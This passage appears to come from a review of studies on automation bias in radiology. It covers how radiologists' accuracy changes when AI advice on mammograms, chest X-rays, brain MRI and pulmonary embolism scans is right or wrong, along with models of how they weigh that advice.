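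The 60-percentage-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The table compares readings with right advice to readings with wrong advice, but does not show how the radiologists would have done without any. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, right advice raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40.

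Some errors on this test may not change what happens to the patient. For example, a radiologist who confuses BI-RADS categories 4 and 5 makes an error, but both categories normally lead to a biopsy.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls the experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias but cautions that the advice was staged, the system was wrong far more often than those in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the study shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not establish how large the effect is in routine screening.

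Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so some of their susceptibility to wrong AI advice may have little to do with its coming from AI.

Radiologists may be more willing to overrule software than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers saw a first opinion from either AI or a person. When that opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from AI. But they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, an error called automation neglect. Final accuracy was lower with AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%) because the AI was less specific at the chosen cut-off.

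### When the software misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when a real product fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit's commercial software, which marked every region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. The researchers deliberately chose many cases the software got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

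On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% (ten cancers) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it. Because the same people read the same mammograms both times, this comparison comes closer to measuring the harm than Dratsch and colleagues' experiment does.

Surprisingly, readers made fewer mistakes on the 14 normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked when they saw the marks than when they didn't. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one example, shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software had given two marks a score of 35 and a third a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did so with the software. The low scores may have reassured them, in which case they were following the software here too, and it helped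 them.

The order of the rounds may also explain part of both results. All ten readers did the unaided round first. In the second round they missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which would also happen if they had simply become less willing to call women back.

The eye-tracking results fit the attention theory, but the changes were small. On cancers the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without, or about 13 pauses instead of 14 over half a minute. On the false alarms, the average pause shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues say in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. That may be right, but one fewer pause in half a minute is a small change to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half. Readers may also have looked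 at a cancer, noticed that the software hadn't marked it, and decided it was harmless. That would be a decision error in Kundel and Nodine's terms, and searching for longer would not prevent it.

In another eye-tracking study, Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports that the radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent more time looking at the lesions. Their gaze also covered less of the breast, according to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, while reading times hardly changed. Concentrating on the areas the software marks is useful when the cancer is there, but a cancer the software has missed could be in the part of the breast that gets less attention.

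Lowering the software's cut-off would make it miss fewer cancers but produce more marks. According to AuntMinnie, readers in Taib and colleagues' study spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

### What happened with older software

Researchers had seen similar effects two decades earlier with older mammography software called computer-aided detection (CAD). In a British trial, 50 professional mammogram readers judged 180 cases with and without the CAD product R2 ImageChecker. On average, it did not change how many cancers they detected. Eugenio Alberdi, who analysed the data further, says in AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* that the average masked both helpful and harmful effects, which depended on the reader and the difficulty of the case.

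The trial included too few cancers that CAD had missed to show how readers responded to them. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. In 20 of the cancer cases, CAD had marked the wrong area or nothing at all. Twenty readers who saw the cases with CAD found an average of only 52% of the cancers.

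This could have meant that CAD had misled them or that the cancers were hard to see. To find out which, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD. These readers found significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was largest for the ones that CAD had failed to mark correctly.

The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, and the second group may have been better readers. Taib and colleagues' experiment doesn't have this problem, because each reader worked both with and without AI. Alberdi and colleagues' readers each saw the cases only once, so they can't have become less willing to call women back in a second round. The two studies have different weaknesses but found the same effect, so the effect is more likely to be real.

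In the 2004 study, the researchers told the readers to examine the films as usual before looking at CAD's marks, but this didn't prevent the difference. ImageChecker placed about two marks on the average case, and it marked 73% of the normal cases in this set. A case without marks was therefore unusual, and readers may have taken it as a sign that the woman was healthy.

American hospitals adopted CAD widely before anyone knew how it would work in practice. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit. Two of the main studies are Lehman's from 2015 and Fenton's from 2007, the 43-clinic study that found more biopsies but no more cancers with CAD. Such studies measure the combined effect of everything CAD changed, so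 they can't show how much of the missing benefit was due to automation bias. The extra biopsies suggest that CAD's many false marks did at least some of the damage.

Today's software is more accurate than CAD, so radiologists have better reason to take its marks seriously, and CAD's record on biopsies is a poor guide to how they will respond. They also have better reason to treat an unmarked image as normal. Taib and colleagues' results suggest that radiologists still tend to miss what the software misses, and this tendency could grow stronger as the software improves.

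### Brain scans, heat maps and language models

Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Nine readers checked 20 cases for aneurysms (bulges in the artery wall) with and without AI. In the cases where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings. The result concerns false alarms, so it doesn't show that experience would protect readers from missing an aneurysm the AI had missed.

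Pesapane and colleagues tested whether it helps to read the image before seeing the AI's advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when breast radiologists saw deliberately wrong advice before reading, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it only after recording their own reading, they changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Reading first offered little protection in this experiment, but Pesapane still tells residents to form an opinion before they open the AI's output, and calls this the easiest protection available. An unaided first reading does at least record what the radiologist thought before the AI influenced her.

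Heat maps helped more. The two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2% when the software also highlighted the area behind its advice, according to AuntMinnieEurope. This is some evidence that post hoc explanations can help doctors. A heat map shows the radiologist where to look, so she can judge the area for herself. But the sham system in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also had a heat map, and its users still followed many wrong suggestions. Pesapane himself warns that a heat map can make a wrong answer more convincing.

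AI can also change how sure radiologists are without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing the AI's. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, while those who changed the rating gave various reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

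Language models can mislead doctors who have only a written description of a case. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Among residents in their first three years, correct decisions about what to do next fell from 77.3% with a right estimate to 45.3% with a wrong one, and from 92% to 48% for malignant cases. Among residents in their fourth and fifth years, the rate barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

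The senior residents in this study resisted wrong advice much better than the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the written cases already described the findings. A resident who read about an irregular mass next to a low risk estimate could see that the two didn't match. On a real mammogram, she would first have to find the mass and recognise that its edge was irregular. Sánchez suggests more generally that AI advice is less useful when checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching an answer without it, though nobody has tested this directly.

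Training in AI doesn't reliably prevent the problem. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received language-model advice with serious errors added in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

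At the RSNA radiology conference that ended on 3 December 2026, researchers presented software that indicates when it may be wrong. It sorts its mammogram readings into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and radiologists are told to rely on their own judgement for the uncertain ones (Hall, 2026, *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*). Average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the new system (the article's summary gives 93%). Specificity and AUC didn't differ significantly.

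A 33-point rise in sensitivity at the same specificity would be unusual without a clear improvement in AUC, so the figures need confirmation in a larger study, which the researchers also call for. The results also don't show how often radiologists followed the system when it was confident and wrong, which a warning about uncertain cases can't prevent.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Laboratory tests contain far more AI errors than ordinary work does. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the software had missed a cancer in nearly one mammogram in four. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year at the cancer rate in PRAIM, 5.7 per 1,000, with software that marks 90% of cancers. The software would miss about three cancers a year, or one in every 1,750 mammograms.

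This makes it possible for AI to help on the whole even if automation bias is as strong in the clinic as in the laboratory. Let *s* be the share of cancers that the software marks, *g* the rise in the radiologist's sensitivity on those cancers, and *l* the fall in her sensitivity on the ones it misses. The overall change in her sensitivity is:

*sg* − (1 − *s*)*l*

A radiologist finds more cancers with the software than without it if *g* is greater than *l*(1 − *s*)/*s*, where *s* is the share of cancers the software marks, *g* is the percentage-point rise in her detection rate for those cancers, and *l* is the fall for the cancers it misses. In Taib and colleagues' test, the software marked 65% of the cancers and *l* was about 32 points, so readers would have needed to gain more than 17 points on the marked cancers to break even. With the same *l*, they would need a gain of 3.6 points if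 the software marked 90% of cancers. Even if they found none of the cancers it missed, which would raise *l* to the full 71 points, a gain of 7.9 points would be enough.

In MASAI, the randomised Swedish trial, screening with AI support found more cancers than standard double reading, as Sánchez reports. Radiologists in the trial may still have shown automation bias, because the total number of cancers found doesn't show how many of the cancers that the software missed would have been found by a radiologist working alone.

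Rare errors may also be harder to catch. A radiologist who has seen the software get a thousand mammograms right has more reason to relax than someone in an experiment where it is wrong every few cases. Evans and colleagues' finding about rare cancers suggests the same, since people may also need stronger evidence before overruling software that is hardly ever wrong. Alberdi and colleagues tried to disguise how often CAD was failing because they worried that readers who noticed would change how they used its marks. If readers in other experiments did notice and became more careful, the laboratory results would understate how often radiologists follow wrong advice in practice.

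Working conditions could also make automation bias worse in practice than in experiments. Complacency appears when tasks compete for attention, as they do when phone calls interrupt a radiologist's reading, whereas people in an experiment can usually concentrate on the test. But they also know that their mistakes won't harm a patient, and some might look harder if a woman's treatment depended on it. The experiments don't show which difference matters more.

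Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, warns in an editorial that Hall quotes that radiologists who are used to good software might not notice if it becomes less accurate after an update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of images that represents its own patients. These tests would show whether the software had become less accurate, but not whether radiologists would catch the extra mistakes. To measure that, a hospital could add cancers the software is known to miss to the routine check that Evans and colleagues suggest.

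## Why does accurate AI advice often fail to improve radiologists?

Radiologists may gain nothing on average from an AI system that is more accurate than most of them, because its advice can improve their judgement on some images and worsen it on others. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The radiologists saw a real program's predictions, right or wrong, so the researchers could measure the benefit of the advice as well as the harm. Experiments with staged wrong advice mainly measure the harm.

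### How the experiment worked

The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Most worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. They saw each X-ray either by itself or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can help explain the image. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung is often pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no persistent cough, cancer becomes more likely.

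The AI was CheXpert, an academic program trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability of each finding from the image alone. Before they started, the radiologists read about its accuracy, looked at 50 examples of its predictions and answered questions about the task. To take part, they had to know that the AI did not use the clinical history.

For each patient, the radiologists moved a slider to show how probable they thought each finding was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

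Showing a radiologist the same X-ray twice, with and without AI, gives the most direct comparison, but she may remember it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used three designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists each read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
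- 35 radiologists each read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it.

Many chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a panel of five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai as the reference standard. They saw the X-ray and the patient's history and estimated the probability of each finding, which counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%.

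### AI advice changed the answers but not the average accuracy

By this standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. Most of them would have agreed with the panel more closely if they had copied its predictions. But the radiologists' unaided answers were still useful, because an ideal combination of a radiologist's answer and the AI's prediction would have had an AUC of 0.88.

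To measure the effect of the advice, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how far each radiologist's probability was from the panel's verdict. A radiologist who gives a probability of 30% is off by 70 points if the panel considers the finding present, and by 30 points if it considers the finding absent. Their estimates imply these averages:

| What the radiologist saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 22.6 points |
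| X-ray and AI | 22.9 points |
| X-ray and clinical history | 21.7 points |
| X-ray, AI and clinical history | 22.1 points |

The small increase with AI could easily be due to chance. The improvement with clinical history was also small, about 4% of the average error, but it was statistically significant.

The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account. When they saw them, their own predictions moved about 18% closer to the AI's, and reading took about 4% longer. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate.

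The benefit of clinical history is less certain than it appears in the table. The five experts had seen the history, so radiologists who also saw it had an advantage in agreeing with them. In one check, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the experts' verdict with the verdict of other participants who had seen only the X-ray. By that standard, history no longer reduced the error, and AI advice increased it by 1.9 points. When the participants used as the standard had also seen the history, access to it reduced the error by 1.4 points. Clinical history probably helps radiologists reach better diagnoses, but the experiment can't fully separate this benefit from the advantage of having the same information as the experts.

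### Where the advice helped and where it harmed

When the AI gave a probability below 20% that a finding was present, its advice made radiologists more accurate. When the probability was in the middle of the range, they became less accurate and made more wrong decisions about follow-up. The AI gave very few probabilities above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about their effect.

The effect also depended on what the radiologist thought without AI. The advice helped when she was unsure and did harm when she was already confident that the finding was absent.

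More information should not make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, because she can always ignore it. If the radiologists had only paid too little attention to good advice, they would have gained less than they could have, but would not have become worse at reading some kinds of X-ray. They must have combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement incorrectly.

Fear of lawsuits is a possible explanation, but two results count against it. A radiologist worried about being sued for a missed finding might raise her estimate when the AI's is higher and keep it when the AI's is lower. But the radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and its advice helped in those cases. Agarwal and colleagues also tested a model in which radiologists always report the higher of the two probabilities, and it fitted the data worse than the model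 they chose.

### How the belief model works

That model uses odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, because one patient has the finding for every four who don't. New evidence multiplies the odds. If the AI gives a particular prediction six times as often for patients with the finding as for patients without it, that prediction multiplies the odds by six.

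Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to give each source its own weight:

log(reported odds) = *b* × log(AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

- The reported odds are those the radiologist gives after seeing both the X-ray and the AI's prediction.
- The AI's evidence is the factor by which she thinks its prediction should multiply the odds.
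- Her own odds come from her answer without AI, and they already take account of how common the finding is.
- The weight *b* shows how strongly she responds to the AI's evidence. At 1 she counts it in full, at 0 she ignores it, and at 0.5 she multiplies the odds by the square root of the factor.
- The weight *d* does the same for her own odds.

If both weights are 1 and the radiologist has the right factor for the AI's evidence, the formula is Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a probability.

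Agarwal and colleagues say that a radiologist shows automation bias if *b* is greater than *d*, and automation neglect if *b* is less than *d*. They use "automation bias" more narrowly than usual, to describe how much weight a radiologist gives the AI in general, not whether she follows it when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

Signal dependence neglect is the mistake of treating the AI's prediction and one's own judgement as independent evidence when both rest partly on the same image features. Suppose a hazy patch at the bottom of the lung influences both the AI's prediction and the radiologist's estimate. She has already counted the patch, so she learns less from the AI's prediction than someone who hadn't seen the X-ray would. If she treats the prediction as entirely new evidence, she counts the patch twice.

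The radiologists' judgements in the experiment overlapped with the AI's. Even among patients given the same verdict by the panel, radiologists without access to the AI gave higher probabilities when the AI's predictions were higher.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In an invented example, a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability of a disease at 20%. She would recommend treatment above 35%. This cut-off is realistic because the median radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding, which implies treating above about 33%.

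The AI then reports a suspicious finding. Overall, it does this six times as often for patients with the disease as for those without. But among patients whose X-rays look as suspicious to her as this one, the ratio is only two, because the AI is partly responding to what she has already seen. Her odds of 0.25 should therefore double to 0.5, a probability of 33%.

| How she uses the AI's finding | Odds multiplied by | New probability | Treat? |
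|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 20% | No |
| Allows for the overlap, full weight | 2 | 33% (correct) | No |
| Allows for the overlap, *b* = 0.5 | 1.41 | 26% | No |
| Ignores the overlap, full weight | 6 | 60% | Yes |
| Ignores the overlap, *b* = 0.5 | 2.45 | 38% | Yes |

Without the AI, she would have made the right decision. If she treats its finding as independent evidence, she makes the wrong decision. This happens even if she undervalues the AI and gives its finding only half weight, because the square root of 6 is still more than 2, so she moves too far towards the AI.

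Automation neglect alone can't make her change a decision she should have left alone, as long as she gives her own odds full weight. If half of the correct evidence is enough to take her over the cut-off, all of it would be too. But neglect will sometimes make her keep a decision she should have changed.

Ignoring the overlap can even move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity, and the AI gives this patient a probability of 30%. For someone who hasn't seen the X-ray, this multiplies the odds of an opacity by 2.4. But the radiologist has seen what looks like an obvious opacity and put the probability at 80%. The AI usually gives a much higher figure than 30% when an X-ray looks like this and the opacity is real, so its prediction should make her less sure. If she treats it as independent evidence and gives it full weight, she raises her estimate to 91%.

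Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities on average than those who didn't. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that using the prediction correctly would have lowered the reported probabilities.

### What the estimates show

Agarwal and colleagues fitted the model to 11,420 judgements that radiologists had made both with and without AI. A version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted far better than two in which they allow for it. Its estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight while treating it as independent of their own.

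With these weights, the radiologist in the example would report 32%, very close to the correct 33%, because her two mistakes almost cancel out. This is luck, since her answer doesn't depend on how much the evidence overlaps. If the AI's finding should have multiplied her odds by only 1.2, the correct answer would have been 23%, and she would still have reported 32%.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the overlap explained where AI did harm. They sorted the judgements by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence.

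| The AI's prediction, treated as independent evidence | Share of judgements | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves her the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| Moves her the right way, but may take her too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Moves her the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to an increase of about 0.2 points, because smaller losses in three quarters of the judgements almost cancelled the large improvement in the other quarter.

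The model correctly predicts the direction of all three changes, but not their size. It predicts that error in the first group would fall by only 1.8 points, but it fell by 9.5. Radiologists must have responded to the AI in ways that two fixed weights don't capture. For example, they may have given it more weight when they were unsure.

The evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they undervalue the AI relative to themselves. Radiologists' stated probabilities aren't always accurate. For example, findings they rate as 30% likely may be present in only 15% of patients. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided answers for this, *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64. The weights were then almost equal, so the radiologists gave too little weight to both sources and hardly favoured their own. The version that ignores the overlap still fitted best.

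The method also assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reports without AI reflect everything she noticed. Agarwal and colleagues used these probabilities to infer what she had already seen, and so how much new information the AI offered. If the probabilities leave out some of what she noticed, the calculation misses part of the overlap between her information and the AI's.

The results don't show why radiologists ignore the overlap. The radiologists may reason badly about evidence, or they may reason well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. They knew that it had used the same X-ray, but this wouldn't tell them how often it responds to the same features as they do. To allow for the overlap exactly, they would need to know how the AI behaves on images that look to them like the one they are reading, and nobody had given them that information.

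### Undervaluing the AI and still being misled

These results may seem to conflict with the experiments in which radiologists repeated the software's mistakes, since the AI might seem unlikely to mislead them if they give it only a quarter of its full weight.

But strong evidence from the AI can change a radiologist's decision even when she gives it only about a quarter of its full weight. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a faint shadow is a real finding, and the AI rates that as very unlikely. She takes this as evidence that should divide the odds by 20, but with *b* at 0.26 she divides them by only about 2.2, and her estimate falls from 50% to 31%. If she follows up findings above 35%, she lets this one go. If the finding was real, she has missed it because of the AI.

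Automation neglect in the model describes an average over many cases, while the experiments on automation bias concern cases where the advice was wrong. The same radiologist can give too little weight to the AI's correct predictions, losing much of their benefit, and still follow some of its wrong ones. She would have to give the AI more weight in some cases and less in others, so telling her to trust it more or less in general would solve one problem and worsen the other.

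Following wrong advice isn't always a reasoning error either. If the AI is right about nine out of ten shadows of this kind, a radiologist who can't tell which ones it gets wrong should usually follow it, and will be wrong about the tenth. Taib and colleagues' test contained far more software errors than ordinary work does, so a level of trust that works well in a clinic could have caused many more mistakes in the test. Their result still matters to the women whose cancers the software misses, but it doesn't show that radiologists give AI too much weight overall.

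### Which radiologists benefit?

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 48% of the radiologists were more accurate on average with AI on the two main findings. Agarwal and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues analysed part of the same data in 2024 and found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit.

This is consistent with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong advice, because using AI well also requires accepting its correct advice. A radiologist who ignored the AI would never be misled by it, but would also gain nothing when it was right.

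Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and found a pattern when he considered their unaided accuracy and calibration together. He measured calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and her accuracy. If two radiologists are both right 90% of the time, one who is 91% confident on average is better calibrated than one who is 98% confident.

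Radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate than others with similar calibration, or better calibrated than others with similar accuracy. The gain differed by about 0.7 percentage points per standard deviation of accuracy and about 0.5 points per standard deviation of calibration. Neither trait alone was a statistically significant predictor, so the result is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding on unaided accuracy.

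A radiologist who makes more mistakes has more to gain from accurate AI advice, but only if she accepts the corrections. If she knows how often she is wrong, she may be more willing to reconsider when the AI disagrees.

A radiologist who has an unlucky day without AI will look inaccurate, and will then appear to improve with AI even if it didn't help her. To avoid this common statistical error, Martin measured each radiologist's gain from AI on one patient at a time, and her accuracy and calibration on all the other patients.

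The finding still needs confirmation. Martin did not register the analysis in advance. In a subsample of 140 radiologists, neither association was statistically significant, and the association with calibration also lost significance when he used a different measure of calibration. He had co-written the earlier study that suggested the pattern. In that study, members of the public judged whether people in photographs were over 21. The data also can't show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy better would make AI more useful to them.

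### Why one analysis finds a gain and the other doesn't

Martin also reports that average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, which is about five fewer mistakes in every 1,000 judgements. Agarwal and colleagues found no average improvement in data from the same experiment.

One reason is that the two analyses cover different findings. Agarwal and colleagues' main result covers two broad findings, while Martin used all 15 for which the AI gave predictions, including fractures and medical devices visible on the X-ray. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Agarwal and colleagues also found no improvement when they pooled 13 of those 15.

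The measures differ too. Martin counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 50% as the panel's, while Agarwal and colleagues measured how far it was from the panel's. Suppose neither of two patients has a certain finding, and AI advice moves a radiologist's estimate from 55% to 45% for one and from 5% to 15% for the other. By Martin's measure, she has corrected a mistake. By Agarwal and colleagues' measure, her average error is unchanged, because she is 10 points closer to the panel for the first patient and 10 points further away for the second.

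Martin's measure is easier to interpret, but it has a weakness when findings are rare. On average, the panel considered the 13 pooled findings present in only 4.3% of judgements, so a reader who called all of them absent would be right almost 96% of the time. Some of the gain could therefore come from radiologists calling fewer findings present, which would raise their accuracy even if they missed a few more real ones. Martin's average doesn't distinguish this from getting better at finding disease.

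### How far the results apply

CheXpert dates from 2019, and current software may be considerably more accurate. A more accurate program would give fewer intermediate probabilities, which were the ones that did harm, so the average effect of its advice could well be positive. Its advice would still overlap with the radiologist's own judgment, though, because both would be based on the same image. CheXpert also gave only probabilities. A program that marks the suspicious area might make it easier for a radiologist to tell whether its advice is based on something new or on the patch she has already considered.

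How the AI compares with radiologists also depends on who sets the standard. It beat 78% of the radiologists when the five experts decided what was present, but only 43 to 48% when the other participants did. In about 30% of cases, the experts' average probability was too close to 50% to give a clear verdict. When Agarwal and colleagues left those cases out, the AI beat 61% of the radiologists, and its advice still didn't help on average. None of these standards shows what was wrong with the patients, so the experiment can't rule out that AI advice sometimes moved radiologists away from the experts' judgment and closer to the truth.

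The radiologists also had little practice with the tool. In the largest of the three designs, each used it for only 30 patients. About 60% had worked with some kind of AI before, but not necessarily one that makes similar mistakes. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, which suggests lack of effort wasn't the problem. None of the patients had an earlier X-ray for comparison, though radiologists often have one in practice. The AI didn't use earlier X-rays, so with them the radiologists might have had more to add to its predictions.

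Agarwal and colleagues first circulated the study in 2023 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, without peer review. They also calculated which cases should go to the AI, to a radiologist or to both. That calculation is based on how the radiologists behaved in the experiment, so it would change if they learned to use the advice better.

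## Can radiologists learn when to rely on AI?

Most experiments give radiologists only a short time with an unfamiliar program, so they can't show whether radiologists improve with years of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists at a large American health system who used the same program for up to five years. The program checks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung, on CT scans that doctors order because they suspect one.

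The health system introduced the software at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. The radiologist then decides whether there is a clot. The data cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans, almost half of which predate the software.

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. When the software found no clot, they disagreed in 2 to 3% of cases throughout.

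Five years after the software was introduced, the median radiologist rejected almost none of its flags, while a few radiologists still rejected about half. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and the software flagged about 11% of scans, or about seven a year for that radiologist. If every radiologist had the same 15% chance of rejecting each flag, about a third of them would reject none of their seven flags, and one in 14 would reject at least three.

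### Why agreement is not accuracy

The fall from 30% to 12% shows that radiologists agreed with the software more often, but not that they made better diagnoses. In an invented example, the software flags 100 suspected clots each year, of which 85 are real and 15 are false alarms. A radiologist rejects 30 of the flags in the first year and 12 in the second.

| | False alarms rejected (of 15) | Real clots rejected (of 85) | Wrong decisions |
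|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Second year, if she learns which flags are wrong | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Second year, if she accepts more flags of every kind | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Second year, if she accepts mostly the wrong ones | 2 | 10 | 23 |

Her agreement with the software is 88% in all three versions of the second year. In the third row she has learned nothing about individual flags. She still makes slightly fewer mistakes than in the first year, because most of the flags she used to reject were real, but she treats nine patients for clots they don't have, up from one. If she could have recognised those false alarms from the image, her automation bias has grown.

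Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the fall could reflect learning or automation bias, and that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and lawsuits. Staff turnover could also explain it. The average radiologist appears in the data for only 1.7 years, so many who were reading in the second year may not have been there in the first. The developer also improved how the software displayed its results, though its core function stayed the same.

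To tell learning from automation bias, researchers would need an assessment of each scan that doesn't depend on the software or the original radiologist. A panel could reread 300 flagged scans from each year without seeing the software's result. If 15% of the flags were false, the panel would find about 45 false alarms per year, enough to show whether radiologists had gone from rejecting nearly all of them to rejecting fewer than half. The researchers should also compare the same radiologists in both years, so that staff turnover can't explain the change.

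Without such a verdict, it is easy to read too much into agreement. Radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones, from which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But because clots are rare, two readers who never saw each other's answers would show a similar gap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the radiologist and the software each find 90% of clots and correctly clear 98% of the other patients, with independent errors. The radiologist would then agree with 97% of the software's negative results and 75% of its positive ones.

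The same problem affects a finding about how closely radiologists examined the alerts. Those who hovered over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the software most often. The study suggests that this may be a "sweet spot", but the radiologists who hovered over more alerts and agreed less may have been catching more of the software's mistakes.

### Deaths and repeat scans

Patients' death rates stayed about the same after the software arrived, which is reassuring about large harms but can't rule out smaller ones. If relying on the software made radiologists miss a clot in one more patient out of every 200, they would miss 210 more clots among the 42,028 patients scanned in the AI period. According to figures that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite, more than 30% of patients die without treatment and fewer than 10% with it, so the misses might cause about 42 deaths. That would raise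 the 30-day death rate from 5% to 5.1%. Chance alone could produce a difference of 0.3 percentage points between groups of this size, and the pandemic and changes in treatment could produce more. Harm from unneeded blood thinners would be even harder to detect in the death rate.

Repeat scans look more useful, because they show what happened after a disagreement. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't flagged, both agreed in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no clot. When a radiologist had rejected a flag, both agreed in 31% of follow-up scans that there was one. The first figure can't simply be counted as radiologists' false alarms, or the second as clots they had missed.

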